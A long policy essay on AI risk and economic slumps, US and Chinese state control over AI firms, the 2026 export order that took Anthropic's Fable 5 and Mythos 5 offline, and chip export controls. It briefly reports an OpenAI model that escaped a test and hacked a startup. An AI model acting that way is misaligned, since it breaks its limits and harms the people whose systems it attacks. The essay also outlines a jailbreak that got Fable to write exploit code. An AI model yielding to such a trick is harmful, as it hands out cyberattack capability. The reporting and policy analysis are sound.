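Historical research is somewhat reassuring for a country that is losing rank. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) studied 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of the largest economies for at least five years. Their policy brief, *Resurrecting Retrenchment* (International Security), reports that 11 to 15 of these countries retrenched, cutting their foreign commitments to match their means. They shifted work to allies, held back military spending and avoided disputes.

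Six of the 15 countries that may have retrenched, or scaled back their strategic commitments, regained their old rank. None of the countries that didn't retrench did. In one to four cases, war broke out around the time the ranking changed. Declining powers were 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another country.

The comparison between countries that retrenched and those that did not is weak, because there may have been only three that did not. Even if each of the three had the same 40% chance of recovery as those that retrenched, there would be a 22% chance that none recovered. The countries that retrenched may also have had better governments or safer borders.

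MacDonald and Parent also write about how to reverse decline. A country that retrenches spends less abroad so that it can recover at home. Their findings support accepting a smaller role in the world, but not letting the economy decline. An American government that followed their advice might even spend the savings on AI.

The political scientist Dale Copeland gives a much less reassuring account in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He argues that major wars usually begin when a strong military power expects a steep and unavoidable decline, because it would rather fight now than later. His best-known case is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat.

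In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland makes a similar argument about trade, that a country that depends on imports becomes more dangerous when it expects to lose them. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after Washington cut off its oil. Advanced chips are not as vital to China as oil was to Japan, but a complete chip embargo during a Chinese slump would be risky.

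Hal Brands and Michael Beckley applied the theory to China in *Danger Zone* (2022). They argued that countries are most aggressive when a long rise begins to stall, because these countries still have great ambitions but less time to achieve them. Brands and Beckley thought China had reached that point and expected the greatest danger in the 2020s. If they are right, Americans should worry about a Chinese decline as well as their own.

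There are good objections to this theory. Germany's leaders acted in 1914 on a forecast about Russia, while their own economy was still growing. The Soviet Union declined in the 1980s without attacking the West, and Britain accepted the rise of the United States. War was uncommon in MacDonald and Parent's cases, even on the highest count. On ISSF, a website for scholars of international security, a review of their later book calls fears of a US-China war over a shift in power "overdrawn and actually dangerous". Nuclear weapons also make a preventive war far less attractive than it was in 1914.

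China also may not have peaked, since its economy is still growing and its AI companies have been catching up. A government that thinks it is gaining in the most important new technology has less reason to risk war. It would have more reason if it expected to be shut out of AI permanently.

Most of these cases involve slow changes in economic rank, while a sudden lead in AI might look like a threat to a country's survival. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely this fear is to cause war. They also mention a milder reaction, in which the country behind develops and deploys AI more recklessly to keep up. This seems much more likely than war, and it could cancel any safety gained from the slump.

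### Who would pay for a slump?

A slump mainly hurts people who have nothing to do with AI. In the recession that began in 2007, the American unemployment rate rose from 5% to 10%. The economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in 2011 that men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs eventually lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. The World Bank estimated that the global financial crisis would leave 64 million more people in extreme poverty by the end of 2010.

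Recessions in rich countries mainly harm people's incomes and security, and do not necessarily raise the death rate. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that a rise in unemployment as large as that of the Great Recession lowers the American death rate by about 2.3%, partly because the air is cleaner.

The harm of a recession is nearly certain, while its effect on AI risk could go either way. Supporters of a delay can reply that extinction would be far worse than a recession. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save about 8 million lives on average, which could justify a recession if it reliably brought that reduction. But a direct limit on AI would have a better chance of reducing the risk and would do much less harm.

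The political effects may last longer than the slump. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that people judge their lives against their own past and against other people's lives. When most people are better off than they used to be, they worry less about how they compare with others and become more tolerant, but when incomes stagnate, they become more protective of their relative position. Friedman connects the weak American growth of the 1880s and early 1890s with racial segregation laws and hostility to immigrants.

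He admits that the Great Depression is a major exception in the United States, where it led to the New Deal and wider social protection. In Germany, the same depression helped bring the Nazis to power. Growth is clearly only one influence on politics.

Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch tested part of this idea on more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870. Far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30% on average after financial crises, with no similar effect after ordinary recessions. An AI crash that spread to banks would therefore be more dangerous politically than a mild downturn. Angrier and more nationalist governments would find it harder to agree on limits to AI.

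### When one side weakens more than the other

*Racing to the Precipice* models the leader's safety as s = lead/e, where e is enmity, so it matters whose economy declines. The table applies this formula to a slump, with e fixed at 0.6. Its figures are illustrations, not estimates for the United States and China.

| Hypothetical case | Lead | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
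| No slump | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The leader weakens | 0.15 | 0.25 | 75% |
| The follower weakens | 0.45 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Both lose a fifth of their capability | 0.24 | 0.4 | 60% |

The leader fares worst if only its own economy declines, because it then has less room for precautions. An ordinary recession would shorten its lead very little, however, and only a severe slump would halve it. In the formula, a weaker follower makes the leader safer, as long as the follower does not become much more fearful.

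In the last row, both countries lose the same fraction of their capability. This also shrinks the gap between them, so the leader feels more pressure. A shared slump is therefore not necessarily safer than a boom.

The formula leaves out the time gained, which is the main reason for wanting a slump. In the shared slump, researchers could make up for the smaller lead by reducing the lead needed for full precautions by a fifth. The leader's safety would then return to 0.5, and any further improvement would make it safer than before the slump. Whether a slump helps therefore depends on how much safety work researchers do during it.

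### What would an AI crash delay?

A crash in AI shares is the kind of decline a government is most likely to have to decide about. Companies would buy fewer new chips, and they might rent out their existing ones cheaply because they had fewer paying customers. University safety researchers could then afford larger experiments, but so could new developers who take fewer precautions.

Some chips might also end up in China. If American orders collapsed, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to ask Washington for permission to sell more there. Chatham House thinks the US government might instead tighten export controls after a crash, to limit its rival's gains. Without tighter controls, an American bust could increase China's compute while slowing American growth.

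Safety budgets would probably shrink too. Suppose 100 safety researchers have two years before a dangerous model arrives, which gives them 200 researcher-years. If a crash doubles the time to four years but halves the number of researchers, the total is still 200. If only a quarter lose their jobs, the total rises to 300. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the same point, that a slower economy only postpones the outcome unless it changes the proportion of work that goes into safety. Yudkowsky would reply that work that has to be done in sequence benefits from the extra two years even with fewer people.

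Funding for AI safety can be fragile. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, had committed about $160 million by September 2022, some of it to AI safety. The exchange collapsed two months later, after a crash in cryptocurrency prices exposed a fraud. Much of the money for AI safety now comes from AI companies and from people whose wealth is in technology shares. A crash would reduce this funding just when researchers were supposed to benefit from the extra time. Governments and charities could prevent this by promising safety researchers several years of funding in advance.

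China might see an American crash as an opportunity. The political scientist Rush Doshi argues in *The Long Game* (2021) that the 2008 financial crisis convinced Chinese leaders that the United States was weakening, and that they became more assertive as a result. Chatham House says Chinese AI draws on state money, universities and hedge funds, which would partly protect it from a crash. It also expects an American turn to military contracts, which would make international rules harder to agree on. China might instead cut its own spending, taking the crash as proof that Americans had overestimated AI, but this is less likely.

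A rebound could cancel much of the delay. Suppose developers normally double the compute in their largest training runs each year, and better methods triple what they get from the same compute, as in the estimate that Federal Reserve economists cite. Training would then become six times as effective each year. If a crash froze spending for two years while methods kept improving, training would become nine times as effective instead of 36 times. If spending then grew at its old rate from the frozen level, developers would be only about nine months behind.

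If investors returned and spending jumped back to its old trend, the delay would disappear. Developers would quickly make up a fourfold shortfall, leaving fewer intermediate models for safety researchers to study. The actual delay might be longer, because a shortage of money for experiments would also slow the search for better methods.

The wider economy might not recover as fully. Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena studied 190 countries in *Growth Dynamics* (2008) and found that output usually does not return to its earlier trend after a financial crisis. AI could therefore return to its old path within a few years while ordinary people were still poorer than they would have been without the crisis.

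A crash might do more lasting good by changing the law. Congress passed strict accounting rules in 2002, after the dot-com crash and the fraud at the energy company Enron, and new banking rules in 2010, after the financial crisis. Anger at AI companies could create a similar chance to pass new laws, and a government that refused to rescue the companies could set conditions for their return to growth. But the 2002 and 2010 laws dealt with losses people had just suffered. After an AI crash, voters would probably ask for protection from bad investments, and lawmakers would have to decide on their own to limit dangerous models.

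## How much do the two governments control their technology firms?

A limit on AI works only if the companies that train frontier models obey it. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models worldwide by sending a single letter. This complicates a claim often made by people who think the United States cannot risk slowing down, that China can halt its companies at will while American companies answer to shareholders and can take the government to court.

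A government can control a company by stopping a product, directing money, obtaining information, restricting people and sales, or choosing who runs the firm. China's government has more power than the US government in most of these areas, but the gap is narrowest for stopping a product, which is what people usually mean by control.

### How China controls its companies

The Communist Party works inside companies as well as through the government. Its rules call for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members, and according to official figures, 73% of private companies had one in 2017. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does, but it has no legal right to do that in a private company. There it recruits members, runs study sessions and gives officials a channel into the firm, so its influence depends largely on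 how much the managers need the government's goodwill.

A "golden share", a small stake (usually about 1%) that carries special rights, gives the state more formal power. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund under the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. State funds have taken similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and the social network Weibo. The best-known golden shares are in businesses that carry news, video and social media, which suggests that officials have mainly wanted them to control content.

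Developers must also register AI services before offering them to the Chinese public. Under a 2024 standard, a developer tests its model on at least 2,000 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The regulator can keep a chatbot off the market, but the rules exempt models that a company uses only internally, and recursive self-improvement would happen inside the company. Officials therefore learn a lot about how a model answers political questions and much less about what its developer is training next. A 2017 law obliges every organisation to help with intelligence work, so officials could demand more information if they knew what to ask for.

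The Chinese state directs money through banks, national funds and local governments. CSIS notes that it usually supports a whole industry rather than a chosen company. This support is hard to predict, since 34% of the industries that receive it get it for only one year and about a quarter get it for over a decade. CSIS finds that the uncertainty raises the cost of capital and makes investors undervalue subsidised companies.

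Travel limits go further than the advice to AI leaders to avoid the United States. In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and could no longer travel abroad freely.

Officials also press companies to buy Chinese chips. According to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others in September 2025 to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only domestic AI chips. This pressure can set a company back. The Financial Times also reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, but the attempt failed and the company went back to Nvidia's.

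### The crackdown on Ant, Alibaba and Didi

In October 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later, the authorities stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Ma's payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion, a record at the time. In April 2021, the competition authority fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites.

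The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on June 30, 2021, although officials had reportedly suggested that it wait. Within four days, the internet regulator opened a security review and told app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later, paid a fine of about $1.2 billion, and could not sign up new users until January 2023.

None of the three companies fought the government in court. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and the founders of ByteDance and the shopping company Pinduoduo had left their top posts in 2021. The government did not publicly order any of these changes, so it is difficult to say how much it was responsible for them.

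Alibaba's American shares lost about 80% of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. Covid lockdowns, a slowing economy and American threats to expel Chinese companies from US exchanges contributed to the fall, but investors had also learned that a company's value could depend on arbitrary decisions by officials.

It is less clear that the crackdown hurt Chinese AI. It hit payments, shopping, ride-hailing and private tutoring hardest. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, when it was over, and Alibaba, its most prominent target, now makes some of China's best models. The crackdown may even have pushed engineers and investors from consumer apps towards technologies the government preferred. But nobody can measure how many companies were never started because founders had become cautious.

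By 2025 the Chinese government wanted private companies' help with growth and technology. In February, Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. A law to promote the private economy took effect in May. It promises equal treatment and restricts arbitrary fines, but it also affirms the Party's leadership, and Chinese courts are not independent enough to enforce the law against the Party.

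### Limits of Chinese control

Local governments supply most of the state's support for industry, and each wants its own AI companies and data centres. In July 2025, Xi publicly asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. His question suggests the central government had not managed to make the provinces specialise. According to CSIS, the State Council has acknowledged that excessive subsidies have led to price wars, and has begun investigating them.

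Private companies also have goals that no ministry gave them, such as Alibaba's pursuit of superintelligence. Officials do not always get their way on chips either. Chinese developers were renting American chips in data centres outside China while officials were promoting Huawei's. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a US rule of November 2026 that aims to close this loophole. Beijing may have tolerated the rentals because it wanted the resulting models. If so, the companies were not defying the government, but its pressure to buy Chinese chips was weaker than it looked.

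Didi's share listing shows a further limit on state control, because the private company ignored an informal warning and the state could punish it only afterwards. Punishing a listing late still deters other companies, but late punishment would be of little use if a dangerous model's weights were already public.

### What American law allows

The US government has no general power to tell a company what to build, so officials use laws written for other purposes.

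US antitrust law is powerful but slow. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over its dominance in search. A judge found in August 2024 that Google had broken the law, and in September 2025 refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The case took nearly five years to reach that ruling, while China fined Alibaba 107 days after announcing its investigation.

Export law is much quicker. The Commerce Department decides which goods and technologies companies need a licence to export, and it can add a requirement overnight. The government has also used licences to raise money. In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to sell.

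The U.S. government has also begun to take stakes in companies. In August 2025 it agreed to acquire nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants into shares. It received no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most questions, so it has less formal say at Intel than the Chinese state gained at ByteDance's subsidiary with a 1% stake. But it also holds a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto some of the company's decisions. CSIS thinks the Intel stake suggests that the government prefers to pick winning firms rather than winning industries, which could limit competition.

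An American president can put great pressure on a chief executive, but usually cannot choose the next one. Two weeks before the Intel deal, President Trump demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over ties to Chinese companies, but Tan kept the job. Jensen Huang left Nvidia in November 2026, but Rhodium Group reports that it was the board that asked him to resign, after a scandal over a company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

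Washington is weakest at obtaining information from the firms. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made developers report their largest training runs to the government, but Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. Since January 2026, a California law has required frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. Federal testing is voluntary. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A month later, Trump put the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, in charge of evaluating the risks. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that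 OpenAI would have preferred the civilian scientists at CAISI.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Procurement gives the US government leverage over any company that wants its business. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but its terms ruled out using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon from a court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and the Pentagon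 then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

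The contract was worth only about 1% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The designation did more harm because it also restricted defence contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Even so, Anthropic kept its terms, grew quickly and sold shares to the public that November. The government was able to punish the company without being able to force it to agree. Anthropic also sued the government and won part of the case. It seems very unlikely that Alibaba would sue the Chinese military over the terms of a contract, and even less likely that it would win any part of the case.

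The US government was itself divided. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet it had about six Anthropic engineers on site to help it use the company's Mythos model, according to a Financial Times report cited in *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

### The order that took two models offline

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory federal licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models to foreigners.

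Anthropic had released the models on June 9. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order within about a day.

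The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, the company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop the release of nearly all new frontier models.

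The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. According to Small Wars Journal, the government believed it could help someone make a cyberweapon. Anthropic described it as a narrow trick in which a user asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order cut off a capability that anyone could still get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and no independent body was responsible for settling the question before the shutdown.

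The legal basis was just as uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

The department also relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which an American company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. But Fable's users never receive the model. They send a question to a server and get an answer back, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is that foreigners can use the answers for distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing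 this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but giving a foreigner that version still does not count as a deemed export.

A small customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23. Three days later, Lutnick let approved American companies and agencies use Mythos again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The government lifted the remaining controls on Fable on June 30, after 18 days. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

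Anthropic made concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster reports of jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research. It also promised to work on a voluntary safety standard for the industry. The order therefore gave the government information it had no general power to demand.

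The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, as summarised in Small Wars Journal, calls this a kill switch without rules. Days before, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, with protections against arbitrary use. Rasser wants Congress to set up a specialist agency that could check such claims and choose a milder remedy, such as limiting one feature. He notes that the order followed months of public hostility between the Pentagon and Anthropic, but thinks the case for a proper process holds whether or not the order was retaliation.

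### Requests that are hard to refuse

In June, while Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and customers needed government clearance to use the model, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

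After more tests by CAISI, OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official saying "no such permission is required or granted". That was legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models and might reasonably have feared the same treatment if it refused.

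Something similar happened with cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on it and to limit later work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says the NSA made the request weeks before it became public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime".

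In their joint statement of December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings but did not announce a pause. Three days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). If the reports are right, this is the clearest case of an American agency trying to slow AI research itself rather than the release of a finished model. It is also the hardest to judge, because both the request and the answer were private.

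The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much more open. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document with Trump on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that stop it from breaking into other systems.
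2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The signatories first set dates on December 3, when they met the government's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form its team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to hold the first board review by the same date.

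Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also choose and pay them. One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had publicly called Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex". Anthropic may therefore feel more pressure to comply than its competitors do, and more than the document's wording suggests.

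### Influence in the other direction

American companies also influence the government that oversees them. The June order began with a call from the head of one company about another's product. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic but also builds its own models, so outsiders can only guess at its motives. Rasser argues that a government without its own experts and procedures acts on companies' unchecked claims, which is a form of capture by industry.

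Nvidia is an example of a company holding the government back. The Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying American AI computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department paused the investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted it, and that it delayed sanctions for months although Bessent and others wanted them. The department imposed the sanctions on November 23, after leaks had caused a scandal.

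Some people have worked in both the technology industry and government. Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI and has also advised Trump. David Sacks was a technology investor before joining the White House. Companies and their executives also spend heavily on elections. A group called Leading the Future started in 2025 with over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stronger safeguards. Rhodium Group reports that Democratic leaders read their victory in the November midterm elections partly as a rejection of the technology lobby, so the industry's influence could shrink.

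Chinese companies also influence policy, but more quietly. They can bargain over the details of a policy but cannot campaign against the officials who made it. Their engineers help write technical standards, and some of their founders sit in the national legislature. After companies and scholars commented on the draft rules for generative AI in 2023, the regulator dropped several strict demands, including one that all output be "true and accurate". Companies also have leverage with local officials, who need successful companies for jobs and tax revenue.

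### Can China halt its firms while the United States cannot?

| Power | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a product | Regulators can remove it within days, and companies rarely resist | An export order removed two models in a day, on doubtful legal grounds. Antitrust cases take years |
| Directing money | State banks, national funds and local governments, usually for whole industries | Contracts, grants and stakes in single companies, but private investors supply most of the money |
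| Obtaining information | Registration, Party organisations and a broad duty to help intelligence agencies | Mostly voluntary testing, plus some state law |
| Restricting people and sales | Travel limits and pressure to buy Chinese chips | Export licences, which can cover a company's own foreign staff |
| Choosing leaders | Some board seats, and pressure that founders rarely resist | Shareholders and boards decide, sometimes under pressure from the president |

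The United States has at least as much control over its firms' products as China does, contrary to the common claim. The American order took effect within hours, while Didi's app stayed in app stores for four days after its listing. The United States may even have an advantage with the most capable models, because a company can switch off a closed model but not an open-weight one. Beijing can stop Moonshot from publishing its next model, but neither government can recall the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

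The claim is closer to the truth about how long a halt would last. Ant never held its share sale, and Didi waited 18 months to sign up new users. In the United States, a customer sued within 11 days of the order, and the government lifted the order a week later. The lawsuit may not have been the reason, but a long American halt would have to survive in court, and this order had a weak legal basis. It stopped American users only because Anthropic could not check nationality. A company that could check would be able to obey a similar order and keep selling to Americans.

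China can also coordinate a whole industry more easily than the United States can. During the university entrance exams in June 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot all turned off features that could have read photographs of exam questions. There was no published order. The shutdown lasted only a few days and did the companies little harm, but American competitors would probably consult their antitrust lawyers before doing the same.

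Neither government is known to have stopped a company from training a frontier model. A company that has to withdraw a product can still build the next one. The June order came closer to limiting research than it first appeared, because it also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models until June 26. But Anthropic could still use its other models and its American staff, and it lost less than three weeks.

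To enforce a limit on training, a government would need both the power to order it and inspectors who know which data centres are running which experiments. Neither registration in China nor voluntary testing in the United States provides that information. Congress could fill part of the gap. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after one of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked a startup in July 2026.

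### What control means for the race

A government that can make its companies slow down can usually also make them speed up. China could order its laboratories to pool their chips, although it has not done so. The US president can use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies fill government orders before those of other customers. Inspectors who know where every large training run takes place would be as useful for a crash programme to build AI as for enforcing a limit on it.

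If Washington licensed frontier models and placed officials in every laboratory, China could see this as preparation for a national project, and Americans could see similar Chinese controls the same way. Each government would reassure its rival more by publishing what its inspectors may do and barring them from using their access to help the military. Trump's choice of the NSA to evaluate models makes it harder to reassure China, because Chinese officials know the NSA as an agency that spies on them.

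The effect on innovation probably depends more on how predictable government control is than on how strict it is. A company can plan for a 60-day safety test, but not for an unexpected letter on a Friday afternoon or a regulator who may take offence at a speech. Both governments have behaved unpredictably, yet frontier AI has advanced quickly in both countries, most likely because the interventions were rare and the potential profits were huge. More frequent surprises might scare off investors, particularly from smaller companies that could not survive 18 days without their main product.

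Control over firms also affects whether a rival believes a government's promises. A treaty can bind private companies if each country passes laws to enforce it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires such laws, and international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in both the United States and China. But the American law lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. An agreement on AI would need similar laws, and China would have reason to look closely for exceptions like this one.

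American promises have different weaknesses from Chinese ones. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule on his first day back in office, so Chinese leaders have little reason to rely on an executive order or a voluntary accord. A law would last longer, but companies could lobby against it or challenge it in court. In China, the Party can bind companies without a vote and release them just as easily and in secret, with no independent court to stop it or free press to report it. In the United States, a disgruntled employee, a journalist or a competitor might well reveal that a company was breaking a limit.

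Neither government can now easily blame its companies for breaking an agreement. Few Americans would believe that Moonshot had carried out a huge training run that the agreement banned without Beijing's consent. Chinese officials who saw Fable 5 disappear in an evening would have equal reason to doubt an American president who claimed to be unable to stop Anthropic.

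## Can the United States slow down without losing its lead?

In late 2026, the United States led China by about three months in public models and had several times as much compute. It could use part of that lead for safety work, use export controls to hold China back while American companies slowed down, or persuade China to slow down too. Of these measures, Washington has so far tried only export controls on a large scale.

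### Spending part of the lead

Some safety work takes too little time to affect the race much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect is so small that "even the sign is uncertain", meaning safety measures might help the United States as easily as hurt it.

A rough calculation supports this for modest measures. Suppose again that methods become three times more efficient each year. A company that moved 1% of its training compute to safety research would then reach each level of ability about three days late. Moving 10% would delay it by about five weeks, and moving half by nearly eight months. The American lead is long enough to allow a delay of five weeks, but not eight months. The delays would stay the same from year to year if the compute came from the training of finished models, but would grow if it came from the experiments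 that produce better methods.

On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). His objection applies to a long pause, but not to measures that would cause delays of days or weeks.

How long the United States could pause before China caught up depends on how much of China's progress comes from American work. AI Futures Project points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker models to distill. If American companies stopped improving their models and China kept its full speed, China would catch up in three months. If half of China's progress came from copying American work, it would need six. Halving American speed instead of stopping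 would double both periods, but the extra time for safety would still be three or six months.

Nobody has measured how much China depends on copying. Even a six-month lead is well short of the extra year or two that Dario Amodei thinks safety researchers could use. Once the lead was gone, American companies would have to speed up again or fall behind China, and they would have no lead left to use if a more dangerous model came later. A slowdown much longer than the lead therefore needs some way to slow China as well.

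### What export controls cover now

The United States has mostly tightened its chip controls since October 2022, but in January 2026 it set conditions for selling some powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, limit sales of each chip to China to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. They also forbid exporters from diverting factory capacity from American customers. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not reaching China.

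Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres abroad. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, cites a South China Morning Post report that remote access to foreign computing would give China the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, aims to stop most of this. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Commerce issued it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describe its main parts:

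- **Rented compute.** Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if they know it will give a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese.
- **Countries with a smuggling risk.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, subject to monthly reports.
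- **Chip factories.** Factories that make or package advanced chips face stricter checks when the designer comes from a country on the restricted list.

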